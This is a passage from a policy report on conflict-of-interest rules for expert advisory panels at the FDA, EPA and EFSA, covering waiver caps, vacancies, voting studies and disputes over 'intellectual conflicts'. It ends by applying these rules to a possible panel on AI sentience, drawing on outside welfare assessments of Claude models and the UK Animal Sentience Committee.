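| Endocrinology | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Lung disease and asthma | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Urological oncology | 0 | 4 | 0 |
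| All fields | 17 | 70 | 30 |

In theory, the FDA could have replaced 16 of the 17 members, but Ackerley and colleagues called a conflict-free panel "speculative". They expected recruiting and screening to cost much more than the FDA was spending, though they gave no dollar figure.

They had good reason to be cautious, because the search could miss conflicts. When FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 members who had needed waivers, they found that three had stated in print that they had no conflicts. If the search cleared conflicted candidates at that rate, and the 40 candidates it didn't clear all had conflicts, about nine of the 30 it cleared would have had one too, leaving 21 without. But the search could also overstate candidates' conflicts, because it counted payments from any drug company, and a member needs a waiver only for a company that the meeting could affect.

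Six public-interest groups drew the opposite conclusion from the study. According to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007), they told the FDA Commissioner that the agency could easily fill its panels with qualified people who had no conflicts. "Easily" is too strong, since nobody had asked any of the 70 candidates whether they wanted to serve. But the search had taken only five hours a member and had turned up a plausible substitute in most fields. The groups also wanted the FDA to adopt rules it had drafted that March. Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007) reports that the rules would have banned anyone with more than $50,000 a year in industry ties and denied a vote to anyone with smaller ties.

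### Empty seats and the waiver cap

The argument returned in 2011, when Congress was preparing to renew the law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA. The cap on waivers was then in its fourth year. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, said in May that it was "difficult finding highly experienced people who do not have conflicts". In July she told a House committee that the FDA had sometimes delayed meetings because it had to excuse nominees after checking their finances. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg said that patient groups and academics had "valid concerns" about the policy. RAPS (2011) reported that Congress seemed likely to relax the rules.

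A coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied for the change. According to Golec and colleagues, the coalition argued that a near-total ban on conflicted members slowed drug evaluation, kept top experts away from the FDA and held back innovation. People waiting for a treatment have an interest in a quick and well-informed decision. The Project On Government Oversight (2011), a watchdog group, pointed out that many patient groups also take money from drug companies, in a letter to Hamburg opposing any relaxation of the rules.

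The letter's best evidence was the FDA's own record on waivers. The cap for fiscal 2010 was about 13 percent of members taking part in meetings, and Hamburg had written that the agency was granting waivers to fewer than 5 percent. The cap for fiscal 2011 was 12.78 percent. The law set that cap at 80 percent of the 2007 rate, so the FDA must have granted waivers for about 16 percent of places in 2007. In a later report to Congress, FDA (2017) put the rate at 1 percent or less in every year since fiscal 2009.

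The FDA could have granted several times as many waivers without reaching the cap, so the cap didn't keep conflicted experts off the panels. The more likely causes are the essential-expertise test in the 2007 law and the FDA's own $50,000 ceiling. Congress repealed the test along with the cap in 2012, yet waivers stayed at 1 percent or less through fiscal 2016, while the FDA's guidance was still in place. Woodcock may have been right that screening made recruitment harder, but the FDA could have fixed much of the problem itself.

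Vacancies don't follow the cap closely either. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Works To Fill Advisory Panel Seats While Tightening Conflict Rules* describes an effort to cut vacancies from around 30 percent of more than 600 seats to 10 percent. The FDA's overall vacancy rate was 35 percent in fiscal 2008, the cap's first year. Gaffney's *FDA Retreats From Earlier Advocacy of COI Rule Changes* (2012) reports that it fell to 19 percent by October 2011, although Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports rates of up to 24 percent in fiscal 2012. Citeline's *CDER Advisory Committee Staffing Improves, But Trouble Spots Remain* reports that 25 percent of seats on the drug panels were still empty almost a year after the repeal. By fiscal 2015 the overall vacancy rate was 11 percent.

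Most of the improvement before the repeal thus came under the strict rules. These figures can't show whether the rules caused the vacancies, because they start after the 2007 law took effect. In early 2012, Hamburg changed her mind and told Congress that she saw no "major areas where a legislative fix is required", but Congress loosened the law anyway. Gaffney suggests that the improvement may explain her change of mind.

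Potential conflicts of interest kept far fewer people off FDA panels in fiscal 2016 than other reasons did. Staff contacted 1,770 people about serving at 64 meetings and lost 91 (5 percent) to potential conflicts and 638 (36 percent) to other reasons. For a July 2016 meeting on skin and eye drugs, they contacted 50 people and lost two to conflicts and 30 to other reasons. Conflicts mattered more for a November 2015 vaccine meeting, where staff lost four of the 20 people contacted to conflicts and one of the 13 who attended needed a waiver.

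The 5 percent figure probably understates how many experts the rules keep off panels. Staff may not contact experts with well-known ties, and an expert who refuses to disclose her finances might be counted as lost for another reason. But the FDA could recruit more experts without changing the rules by making the work easier to fit around a job.

Both sides in the 2011 debate also used the same national survey of academic researchers to make general arguments about the supply of experts. The Project On Government Oversight noted that almost half had no relationship with industry. Golec and colleagues noted that those with industry relationships published more of the top research. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows how many people without ties understand a particular drug. The Union of Concerned Scientists took a more direct approach by nominating more than 60 scientists without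 conflicts, which it said was enough to fill half the vacancies. RAPS reported the nominations but not how many the FDA accepted.

### When a tie stands in for expertise

Filling a seat with someone less knowledgeable could still change the panel's advice. The main evidence comes from *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), which studied votes on FDA drug panels. Members with what the FDA treats as a conflict were slightly but consistently more likely to vote for approval. Under a broader measure of financial ties, however, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' own characteristics, such as their level of expertise, influenced their votes more than money did.

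Cooper and Golec also report that after Congress tightened the rules, the law effectively excluded conflicted members, the average expertise of panel members fell sharply, and members voted for approval more often. If they are right, a law meant to protect panels from industry's influence made them more likely to endorse industry's products. One possible reason is that less expert members are worse at spotting weaknesses in a company's data.

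The effects of industry ties and expertise are hard to separate because companies prefer to hire experts. Suppose a pool of 20 advisers contains ten leading specialists, who support half the drugs they see, and ten others, who support 70 percent. Companies hire eight of the specialists and two of the others. If the money has no effect, the advisers with ties will support 54 percent of drugs and those without ties 66 percent. Anyone who ignored expertise would conclude that industry money makes people stricter. If the money instead makes each paid adviser ten percentage points more likely to support a drug, the two groups will support 64 and 66 percent, and the bias will be hard to detect by comparing them.

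In the 2013 report by Golec and colleagues, which covers 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012, experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2 percent of the time and experts without them 62.6 percent. The small difference could mean that conflicts have little effect, or that bias and expertise partly offset each other. Researchers can adjust for expertise only as well as they can measure it, and a count of publications doesn't show who understands a particular disease. Combining all ties in one measure could also hide the bias that Pham-Kanter found among members tied only to the sponsor.

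In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Camara and Kyle used a statistical model of members' votes to try to estimate skill and bias separately. They identified ties from members' publications and government reports. Members with ties published more and won more federal research grants. In the model, ties were associated with greater skill and a higher chance of voting for a drug, but removing the ties would have changed the votes only slightly. By these estimates, a panel that excluded members with ties would lose some skill and remove only a small bias. The direction of the bias is still in dispute, because Cooper and Golec, using a broader measure, found a bias in the opposite direction.

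The effect that Cooper and Golec attribute to the 2007 law is less certain than their finding that average expertise fell. The FDA's own $50,000 ceiling may explain part of that effect. Approval votes would also have risen, regardless of who was voting, if the drugs that went to panels after 2007 were better or had stronger trials.

Golec and Cooper had earlier tried to test whether conflicted members voted well, in *Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks* (2015). They found that conflicted members' votes for approval matched the FDA's final decision more often than other members' did, but the FDA reads the votes before it decides. They also checked votes against share prices, on the theory that a recommendation that surprises investors is more likely to be wrong. By that standard, members with and without conflicts did equally well. The Searle Civil Justice Institute at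 George Mason University published both the 2013 report and this one. Its board of overseers included a Pfizer lawyer at the time of both reports, and GlaxoSmithKline's general counsel at the time of the first.

### Need or habit in oncology

Members of the oncology panel receive nearly half of the FDA's conflict-of-interest waivers for drug panels, not counting opioid panels. The FDA may need their expertise, or it may keep inviting specialists it already knows without looking much further.

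The 2007 search offers some evidence that the FDA accepted conflicted experts out of habit. Of the eight oncologists and haematologists it found, six had stated that they had no conflicts, a higher share than in almost any other field. At a two-day oncology meeting in September 2006, eight people had waivers, five of them for more than one topic. Three of the people with waivers were temporary members or patient representatives, so the FDA had accepted conflicts even in people it picked for that meeting.

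The claim that panels need experts with conflicts looks more plausible in narrower specialties. None of the four urological oncologists in the search had declared that they had no conflicts. A panel on a bladder cancer drug might have trouble finding one without conflicts, while a panel that needs a general oncologist or a statistician probably wouldn't. These numbers are very small, and they date from before the FDA tightened its rules.

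The FDA has recently granted about as many waivers per recusal in oncology as on its other panels. This counts against one version of the habit explanation, that the agency is more lenient with cancer specialists. But the figures cover only experts whom staff had already chosen to invite. To tell whether the FDA grants waivers out of need or habit, outsiders would have to see whom else it considered before each one. Guidance that the agency withdrew in 2019 had told staff to document this in most cases.

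### The European argument

Drug companies in Europe make much the same argument as Woodcock. Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports that their federation, EFPIA, objected to a new policy at the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU. EFPIA warned that interpreting "conflict of interest" strictly could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised. The point about specialisation is reasonable, though EFPIA's members also benefit when scientists who work for them sit on the committees that judge their drugs.

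At EFSA, the 2023 evaluation found that staff and experts had similar worries about stricter rules, and the consultants who wrote it shared them. Parliament wanted EFSA to judge every interest against the agency's whole remit. EFSA has never done this, so its recruitment since 2017 can't show whether those worries were justified.

EFSA's tightening of its rules in 2012 is a closer test. EFSA turned away 85 experts under those rules, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but it still had 209 on its panels in 2013 and 211 at the end of 2015. It could evidently fill its seats, but these totals don't show whether the replacements knew as much. A useful test of the cooling-off period that EFSA added in 2017 would compare how many people applied before and after the change, and how much they had published in their panel's field.

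EFSA also loses less expertise to its strict rules than one might expect from its ban on waivers for panel members. It allows experts a good deal of industry research funding, so many people whom the FDA would have to recuse or grant a waiver can join an EFSA panel without needing an exception.

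## Does a strong opinion or earlier testimony count as a conflict?

Experts who know a product well have often already said in public what they think of it. Companies and regulators sometimes call this an "intellectual conflict", meaning a public position, earlier testimony or scientific commitment that might bias a panel member the way money might. In all four prominent disputes over the idea at the FDA and the EPA, the challenged experts had criticised the product or testified against its makers.

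### Sanjay Kaul and prasugrel

In February 2009 an FDA panel reviewed prasugrel, a blood thinner that Eli Lilly had developed with Daiichi Sankyo. The drug made heart attacks less likely but internal bleeding more likely. Lilly argued that doctors could limit the danger by not giving it to certain patients, including those over 75. Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist who specialises in evaluating clinical trials, was due to sit on the panel. The previous November he had criticised Lilly's evidence in talks at a heart conference and predicted that prasugrel would be a "niche" product at best.

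Perrone (2009) reports in *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel* that Lilly contacted the FDA days before the meeting and suggested that Kaul had "an intellectual bias" against prasugrel. Junior officials decided it was too late to assess the charge properly, so they took him off the panel. Nine members then voted unanimously for the drug.

Three weeks later Woodcock, the head of the drug center, said the officials who excluded Kaul should have consulted their superiors. The agency had by then concluded that he had no unreasonable bias. Lilly said it had only told the FDA about his history with the drug. The FDA stood by the vote because it thought the discussion had been robust without him, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA erred in excluding expert from review*.

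Kaul's vote could not have reversed a 9–0 result, but his questions might have changed other members' minds. The officials' choice also set a bad precedent. If staff exclude an expert whenever they run out of time to assess a complaint, a company can get a critic removed by filing a weak complaint late.

Pink Sheet's *Prasugrel Intellectual Bias* reports that the FDA responded by improving its screening for intellectual conflicts, and that Congress asked for an explanation. Kaul later served on the FDA's heart-drug panel and took part in all three of its reviews of another blood thinner, rivaroxaban, according to Pink Sheet's *Prasugrel Advisory Committee Highlights FDA's Continued Credibility Gap*.

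### Sidney Wolfe and the drospirenone pills

The FDA restricted another critic, Sidney Wolfe, in December 2011, this time with Woodcock's agreement. Two of its panels were to meet jointly about Yaz, Yasmin and other birth control pills containing the hormone drospirenone. Wolfe, a doctor who directed Public Citizen's health research group, had served on one of the panels for more than three and a half years. His group told readers of its newsletter not to use Yaz or Yasmin.

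Wolfe writes in *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting* that the FDA phoned him less than 48 hours before the meeting and barred him for an "intellectual conflict of interest", citing the newsletter. The agency seems to have acted on its own initiative. Bayer, which makes Yaz and Yasmin, said it had no input into who sat on the panel.

The FDA first offered Wolfe time to speak as a member of the public, then a non-voting seat like the industry representative's. He refused both. Worst Pills, Best Pills News (2012) reports in *Removal of Dr. Wolfe From FDA Advisory Committee Meeting Is Bad Policy* that he eventually took the non-voting seat under protest.

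Wolfe pointed out that other members had probably already decided whether to prescribe the pills to their own patients, so they had opinions too. He had withdrawn from four earlier meetings because Public Citizen had petitioned the FDA to ban the drugs under review, but it had not petitioned for a ban on Yaz or Yasmin.

An agency can reasonably treat someone who has asked it for a particular decision differently from someone who only has an opinion. But Wolfe was a borderline case, because the panel had to vote on whether the pills' benefits outweighed their risks, and he had more or less answered that question in his newsletter. An editor who has told the public to avoid a pill would also find it more embarrassing to change his mind than a doctor who has quietly stopped prescribing it.

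The panel had ten studies of blood clots to consider. *FDA Advisors on Yaz and Yasmin Have Industry Ties* (2012), a letter from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) to the FDA Commissioner, explains that Bayer had paid for three of them, and those three found no greater risk than with other pills. The other seven, taken together, pointed to a higher risk. Members voted 15 to 11 that the benefits outweighed the risks.

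A month later the Washington Monthly and the medical journal BMJ reported that at least four voting members had worked for companies that made or licensed the drugs, or had received research money from them. All four had voted in favour. Wolfe's vote alone would not have changed the result, but without those four votes the panel would have split 11 to 11, and a no vote from him would have created a majority against the pills.

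The four members' ties were not equally serious:

- The acting chair had run four trials for Bayer or a company it later bought, between 2005 and 2008. She said she had received no personal funding.
- A second member had acknowledged research funding from Bayer in articles published in 2008.
- A third had finished a study for another company, on a different drug, a month before that company signed a licensing deal with Bayer.
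- The fourth had been a paid consultant to Bayer in 2010. That October she attended a company meeting about contraceptives that included drospirenone pills.

The consultant's tie is the hardest to dismiss, but the October meeting was almost 14 months before the panel met, just outside the usual 12-month window for appearance issues. All four members said they had told the FDA about their relevant work. Warner (2012), an acting FDA associate commissioner, wrote that the agency had found no financial interests that would have kept members off the panel.

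The FDA may have followed its rules on money, but it took away a critic's vote because of what he had published, while a recent consultant to the manufacturer kept hers. The critic, Wolfe, stayed on his regular panel until his term ended the following May. In April 2012 the FDA required new warnings on the pills' labels, although it said the studies had not given consistent estimates of the extra risk, according to RAPS. The panel had backed a label change by 21 votes to 5.

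### Deborah Rice and the flame retardants

At the EPA, a complaint about a reviewer's opinions became mixed up with a complaint about her disclosure form. Deborah Rice was a toxicologist for the state of Maine and had previously worked at the EPA. In 2006 an outside organisation that ran peer reviews for the agency picked her to chair a panel of five scientists reviewing the EPA's draft assessment of four flame retardants, including deca, which is used in the plastic casings of televisions. The reviewers wrote separate comments and did not have to agree.

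Bialek (2009) describes what happened in *No Violations Found Regarding Removal of Comments from an External Peer Review*, a legal review by the EPA inspector general's office. Asked on the disclosure form whether she had made public statements or taken positions on the chemicals, Rice answered no, but mentioned that she had written a review of their health effects for Maine's legislature. On 15 February 2007, a week before the panel met, she testified to the legislature in favour of banning deca. The next day the organisers asked the reviewers to confirm that nothing had changed, "particularly financial changes", and she replied that nothing had.

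The American Chemistry Council complained in May, calling Rice "a fervent advocate of banning" deca, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA listens to lobbyists, boots expert* reports, and suggesting that she might have influenced the other reviewers. EPA staff found no evidence that she had, and noted that the other reviewers had made many of the same points, so her comments hadn't changed the report's substantive conclusions.

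The agency deleted her comments in August anyway, months after the panel had finished. In November, after another letter from the council, it added a note attributing the deletion to "the perception of a potential conflict of interest".

Bialek concluded that the EPA had broken no rules, mainly because its handbook did not cover complaints that arrived after a panel had met. But he found that officials had given inconsistent reasons. Two told investigators that the problem was her failure to disclose her testimony. The published note cited a potential conflict of interest, and a letter to Congress cited a possible lack of impartiality.

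If the testimony itself disqualified Rice, she would have lost her place even if she had reported it. But if the problem was that she hadn't reported it, the EPA might have accepted someone with the same opinion who had filled in the form correctly.

In *Testimony of Deborah Rice, Ph.D*, Rice told a House committee that she had formed her opinion of deca through her paid work for Maine. If an informed opinion counted as bias, she argued, only people who knew nothing about a chemical could review it. She added that Maine had asked whether safer substitutes existed, whereas the EPA was calculating how much of each chemical a person could safely consume. She was also the only reviewer whose initial comments criticised one feature of the experiments behind the EPA's figures, and the chemistry council had made the same criticism.

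This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it doesn't explain her answers on the form, which she didn't discuss in her testimony.

Critics accused the EPA of a double standard. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, looked at seven EPA panels from 2007 and found 17 members who had industry jobs or funding, or who had publicly said that the chemicals under review were safe. One worked for ExxonMobil and sat on a panel about ethylene oxide, which the company makes. But the group counted people for their public statements, so it was using the same idea of intellectual conflict that the chemistry council had used against Rice.

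In late 2009 the EPA and several manufacturers agreed to phase out deca. The Center for Public Integrity treats this as proof that Rice was right about the chemical. She may have been, but reviewers have to disclose their public positions whether or not those positions prove correct.

### The tobacco advisers

The cases of Kaul, Wolfe and Rice involved opinions they had expressed, but the dispute over the FDA's tobacco panel also involved money. In 2009 Congress told the FDA to set up a twelve-member panel, whose tasks included a report on menthol cigarettes. Tobacco companies sued over three of the members. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, they complained that all three had consulted for companies that developed nicotine replacement therapies, which help smokers quit, and had testified as expert witnesses in lawsuits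 against tobacco manufacturers.

In July 2014 a federal district court in Washington ruled for the companies. According to Public Citizen, the court found that the three panel members had financial conflicts of interest and that their consulting and testimony created the appearance of conflicts. It ordered the FDA to reconstitute the panel and stop using its menthol report, which it called "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy" (Cormier and Clissold, 2016, *DC Circuit Vacates District Court Regarding TPSAC*).

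The FDA appealed and won in January 2016 on a different question, whether the companies had standing to sue. The D.C. Circuit held that they did not, because they had not shown the required kind of injury. The injuries they claimed included a greater risk of unfavourable regulation and the three members' access to confidential company information, according to Justia's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2016). At the time, the FDA had asked for comments on possible menthol rules but had not adopted any.

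*FDA Dodges a Bullet* (2016), a summary by the law firm Venable, explains that after the appeal the FDA could use the report and did not have to replace the panel. The appeal judges did not decide whether the three members had conflicts, so the case does not settle whether an expert witness may serve on an agency's panel.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the companies, went too far when it warned that blocking such lawsuits would end all meaningful enforcement of the conflict rules in court. Four years later, scientists whom the EPA had excluded for holding its grants persuaded several courts to hear their cases. But they were objecting to their own exclusion, and it seems to be much harder for a company to get a court to remove someone an agency has chosen.

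### Is a strong opinion a conflict?

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in a 2016 article, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, that agencies should not treat opinions as conflicts. In their view, opinions are part of expertise. They also argued that opinions are visible, that an agency can balance them by choosing members who disagree, and that calling them conflicts distracts from financial conflicts.

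The disputes at the FDA and the EPA support much of this. Kaul had given public lectures, Wolfe had published a newsletter, and a newspaper had reported Rice's testimony. By contrast, the drospirenone panel's industry ties came to light only through journalists, court documents and old journal articles. The FDA's decision about Wolfe suggests that the agency was more worried about a critic's opinion than about a consultant's recent work.

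Those who would count strong opinions as conflicts argue that money is only one source of bias. A scientist who has defended a theory for twenty years may be as reluctant to give it up as a consultant is to offend a client. They want panel members to declare such commitments and agencies to exclude people whose commitments are strong enough. The National Academies committee partly agreed, since it didn't rank money as more corrupting than other motives.

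Even if opinions can bias people as much as money can, agencies shouldn't necessarily exclude people for both. A panel can often find a cardiologist who owns no shares in Lilly, but it will struggle to find one who has studied prasugrel's trials closely and has no opinion of them. Excluding everyone with an opinion would mostly leave people who hadn't read the evidence, as Rice and Wolfe both argued.

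Excluding only the people someone complains about would be worse, because companies have the most reason to look for criticism of their products. Lilly and the chemistry council both benefited from complaining. An expert who had praised prasugrel might have prejudged it just as much as Kaul, but Lilly would have had no reason to report him.

But balance has its own problems. Somebody has to decide which opinions to represent and how many members should hold each one, and at the EPA that person is the Administrator, who may favour one of them. Balance also works better in a group that debates than in a set of separate reviews. *EPA Can Improve Its Process for Establishing Peer Review Panels* (2009), the EPA Office of Inspector General's follow-up to the Rice case, notes that the Science Advisory Board seeks consensus and can offset one member's bias with another's. The office that ran the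 flame-retardant review didn't seek consensus, so it preferred to exclude people with potential biases.

That preference is hard to justify. Rice had no vote that could change the result, and EPA staff could compare her comments with four other reviews and reject any of hers that seemed unfair. If anything, an agency can tolerate a strong opinion more easily in a separate written review than in a close vote like the one on drospirenone.

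Requiring an expert to declare an opinion is a milder remedy than excluding her. It places little burden on her, since the opinion is usually public already, and other members can then ask what evidence would change her mind. A panel could reasonably go further when a member has publicly answered the exact question it will vote on. By that standard, the FDA had a stronger case for restricting Wolfe than the EPA had for deleting Rice's comments.

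### Opinions, paid testimony and one's own research

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for a prior view, payment from one side of a dispute, and a stake in one's own research. A toxicologist who says in a lecture that a solvent damages the liver has a prior view. If lawyers then pay her to say so in court, she has also earned money from one side. She may want more of this work, and opposing lawyers could use a softer position on a panel to challenge her testimony. If the main evidence against the solvent is her own study, she has a stake in the panel's opinion of that study, even if nobody has paid her to defend it.

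Paid testimony is therefore closer to consulting than to opinion, even when it is against an industry, as the tobacco advisers' was. Rice's testimony was different because she gave it to a legislature as part of her job with the state.

Expert witnesses can also know things that a panel needs to hear. David Kessler, a former FDA Commissioner, was a witness for women suing Bayer. His report quoted a 2004 draft in which Bayer employees found that blood clots were reported several times more often for Yasmin than for three other pills. The FDA did not give the drospirenone panel his report because a court unsealed it after the deadline for submissions. An agency can hear such a witness as a guest speaker.

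The table shows how the written rules treat each situation. The EPA entry on opinions comes from the 2006 edition of the agency's peer review handbook, which was nonbinding guidance.

| | FDA | EPA | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior view | Not among the examples in its 2016 draft guidance, but a catch-all clause could cover it | Staff should generally avoid experts who have "taken sides", though public disclosure may be enough | Screening looks at jobs, payments and roles more than opinions |
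| Paid testimony | Members declare the past 12 months; involvement in a related lawsuit may raise an appearance issue | The same federal ethics regulation applies to special government employees | Paid work for a company would probably count as a consultancy |
| Own research | Members should not review their own work | Members withdraw when their research comes up | Members sit out discussion of their own study, and can't join if it is the main subject |

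The agencies agree most on how to handle a member's own research, probably because the problem is easy to identify and a narrow recusal solves it. If a member's study is nearly all the evidence, EFSA's approach of keeping her off the group makes more sense than recusal.

The rules on testimony don't always cover older work. One member of the drospirenone panel had received consulting fees in 2006 from a law firm that represented Bayer. He told reporters he hadn't declared the fees because the FDA didn't ask about unrelated consulting from that long ago. FDA staff could treat involvement in an older lawsuit as an appearance issue under the 2016 draft, but only if they knew about it.

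The rules are vaguest about opinions. In 2009, the EPA's inspector general found that neither the handbook nor the White House guidance it was based on defined "impartiality", and recommended that the agency provide definitions or examples. The EPA's research office agreed.

The FDA's draft mentions positions on a product only in the case of a member who helps run a charity that takes the sponsor's money. Under the draft, staff should be less willing to authorise her if the charity has taken a position on the product. The draft has no example of someone like Wolfe, whose organisation had condemned a product but had no tie to its maker. A scientist considering publishing a harsh review of a drug can't tell from the draft whether the review would later bar her from voting on that drug.

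## How could these rules be applied to a panel on AI sentience?

An AI sentience panel would be a group of outside experts who judge whether an AI system may have experiences that matter morally. The FDA, the EPA and EFSA have never put a question like this to a panel, but the members could have the same kinds of ties as those agencies' advisers, such as shares, consulting fees and research grants. No government seems to have set up such a panel yet, though a small or very recent one could have escaped notice. For now, AI companies decide whether outsiders examine their systems, and which outsiders to invite.

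### Outside assessments of Claude

The best-documented examples concern Claude, the family of AI models that Anthropic sells. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on the abilities and risks of a new model, Claude Opus 4. The report, called a system card, included an assessment by Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems can be conscious and whether things can go well or badly for them. Eleos relied mainly on long interviews with the model.

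The model's answers depended heavily on the conversation. It usually said that it didn't know, but with simple changes of wording, Eleos could get it to claim that it was a person or to describe itself as a pattern-matching system with no consciousness. An interviewer who expected either of those answers could therefore have gotten it, which is a good reason to ask what interests the interviewers have.

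Eleos also assessed Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. It conducted 259 interviews by hand with two unfinished versions of the model, and found it much less suggestible than Opus 4. It also found that the model's statements closely followed Anthropic's account of Claude's nature in its "constitution", a document about the character and values it wants Claude to have. Screening panel members would not address this influence, because the developer exerts it on the system that the panel is judging.

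Anthropic describes the 2026 assessment as independent, but in its accounts of the two assessments it doesn't mention whether it paid Eleos or what interests the interviewers had. The 2026 card also covers about 20 hours of sessions with a psychiatrist whom Anthropic doesn't name, so outsiders can't look up that person's ties. The psychiatrist also wrote a test of 475 prompts, and another Claude model scored the responses. None of this shows that anyone had a conflict, and Eleos may have published its terms elsewhere. But the system cards contain less information about the assessors than the FDA publishes about a panel member who needs a waiver.

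According to MATS, a research training programme, Eleos's managing director, Rosie Campbell, used to work at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. An NYU listing (2025) shows that she and Eleos's founder, Robert Long, appeared with Anthropic's Kyle Fish at a public event to present Anthropic's findings and their own. These are normal contacts in a small field, but a declaration of interests would list them in one place. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Long for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, did begin by declaring a conflict of interest.

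Anthropic also assesses its own models. JD Supra's *When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk* describes the February 2026 welfare section for Claude Opus 4.6, which covered signs of positive and negative emotion, self-image and inner conflict, along with interviews before release. Anthropic has issued several system cards since, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Mythos Preview was the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that the company's welfare assessments could not be trusted. That remark is hard to weigh because Anthropic also trained the model.

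Other non-profits that work with AI companies have published differing rules on money. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI charges developers for consulting so that it doesn't subsidise private companies, and claims strict safeguards for its independence (*We are committed to transparency*). The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, accepts only charitable donations, although its partners include AI companies. Refusing a fee removes a financial tie, but an unpaid assessor still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and may want to be invited back.

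### Proposals on independence

Detailed proposals about who should be allowed to assess AI welfare are hard to find. The nearest is an open letter about academic publishing. The philosophers O'Connor and Callender (2026) explain and defend it in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They want philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. Philosophers would probably fill several seats on an AI sentience panel, and O'Connor and Callender say their field has almost no norms for declaring conflicts, financial or otherwise.

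The letter quoted in Leiter Reports (2026) calls ties between philosophers and companies that make AI products "especially common". According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor told the journal Science that connections between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in the last five years. Industry money reaches philosophers through research centres, fellowships and consulting.

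She and Callender worry about what they call the tobacco strategy, in which a company funds honest research on questions that suit it. A soft drinks company, for instance, can pay for studies of exercise. By inference, an AI developer could fund only those philosophers who already doubt that its products can suffer, without any of them having to change what they write. A declaration would show that each had taken the money, but not whom the company had turned down.

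Readers of their post disagreed about how far the rules should go:

- Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but asked whether journals might later refuse to review industry-connected work. Callender answered that the letter asked only for transparency. He mentioned intermediate measures too, such as the special review that tobacco money triggers at the University of California.
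- Patrick Lin signed the letter but feared that the requirements could become a burden, for example if academics had to trace who had paid for every conference trip. He also asked whether journals should apply the policy to their reviewers and editors, whose role is closer to a panel member's than an author's is.
- Victor Kumar, who also replied in Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepted disclosure but argued that professional and social incentives bias AI ethics more strongly against the industry. Callender replied that a few industry-funded writers can have a large effect on public debate even when most of the literature disagrees with them.

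Kumar's objection matters more for a panel than for a journal. If he is right, a panel that excluded everyone with industry money would still be biased, and its members' declarations wouldn't reveal it. But he would need evidence that career pressures affect philosophers' conclusions about sentience in particular, and criticising AI companies is different from believing that their systems are conscious.

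### The UK's Animal Sentience Committee

The UK's Animal Sentience Committee, a public body that works on a related question, already has rules about its members' interests. It reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to the welfare of sentient animals when making policy. Parliament decided which animals count as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, and a minister, not the committee, can amend the list. The committee is still active, and in February 2026 it published a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Impact of definitions of animals in law*.

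Under the Animal Sentience Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2023), members serve as individuals, not as representatives of an organisation or sector. Every year they declare their jobs, consultancies, paid work and shares. The same rules apply to ties to the farming industry and to animal protection societies. Members also declare some interests that bring them no personal income, such as a company grant to a research unit they run, and political interests, such as membership of a direct-action group.

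The committee asks its members to disclose a lot but excludes few people automatically. A member with a direct commercial interest in a topic must declare it at the meeting, then decide with the chair whether to leave the discussion. The minister can dismiss a member whose conflict threatens the integrity of the committee's work. Members are automatically barred from helping to scrutinise a decision if they advised a government department on a related policy through certain other expert committees.

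The Animal Sentience Committee's *Register of members' interests* (2024) has no minimum value for declarable interests. The chair owns a farm and shares in the supermarket company Tesco. Penny Hawkins works for the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. Christine Nicol, a professor who studies poultry welfare, lists egg companies and the RSPCA among the funders of her research since 2003. Another member declares a friendship with someone who has an interest in a tuberculosis test.

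This shows who has paid for Nicol's research but not how much, so readers couldn't calculate the share of funding that EFSA uses to decide whether an expert may join a panel. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *register of interests* (2024) also names research funders and has a heading for employers in the last five years.

EFSA bars employees of non-governmental organisations, so it would exclude Hawkins, and probably the farm-owning chair as well. Nicol, however, lists occasional work on EFSA panels about laying hens. The British committee seats people from both sides of the argument and publishes their ties. An AI sentience panel that copied it could include an AI company's engineer and a campaigner for AI rights, if both declared their jobs.

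The rule against reviewing one's own advice would also work well for a panel on AI sentience. Eleos staff who had assessed a Claude model could presumably serve on the panel but would leave the room when it considered their assessment.

### Three candidates

Suppose a regulator asks a panel whether one developer's newest system may be sentient, and plans to restrict how the company uses it if the panel thinks so. Three people apply:

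- A computer scientist owns $40,000 of shares in the developer's parent company, which trades on a stock exchange.
- A neuroscientist stopped consulting for the developer 18 months ago and still gets 30 percent of her research money from it.
- A philosopher has no financial tie to any AI company, but his book argues that no digital system can be conscious.

None of the three agencies has applied its rules to AI sentience, so the outcomes below are inferences. In both US examples, the candidates are special government employees. In the EPA example, the panel is reviewing a draft rule for all AI developers, which is closer to the usual work of the agency's Science Advisory Board.

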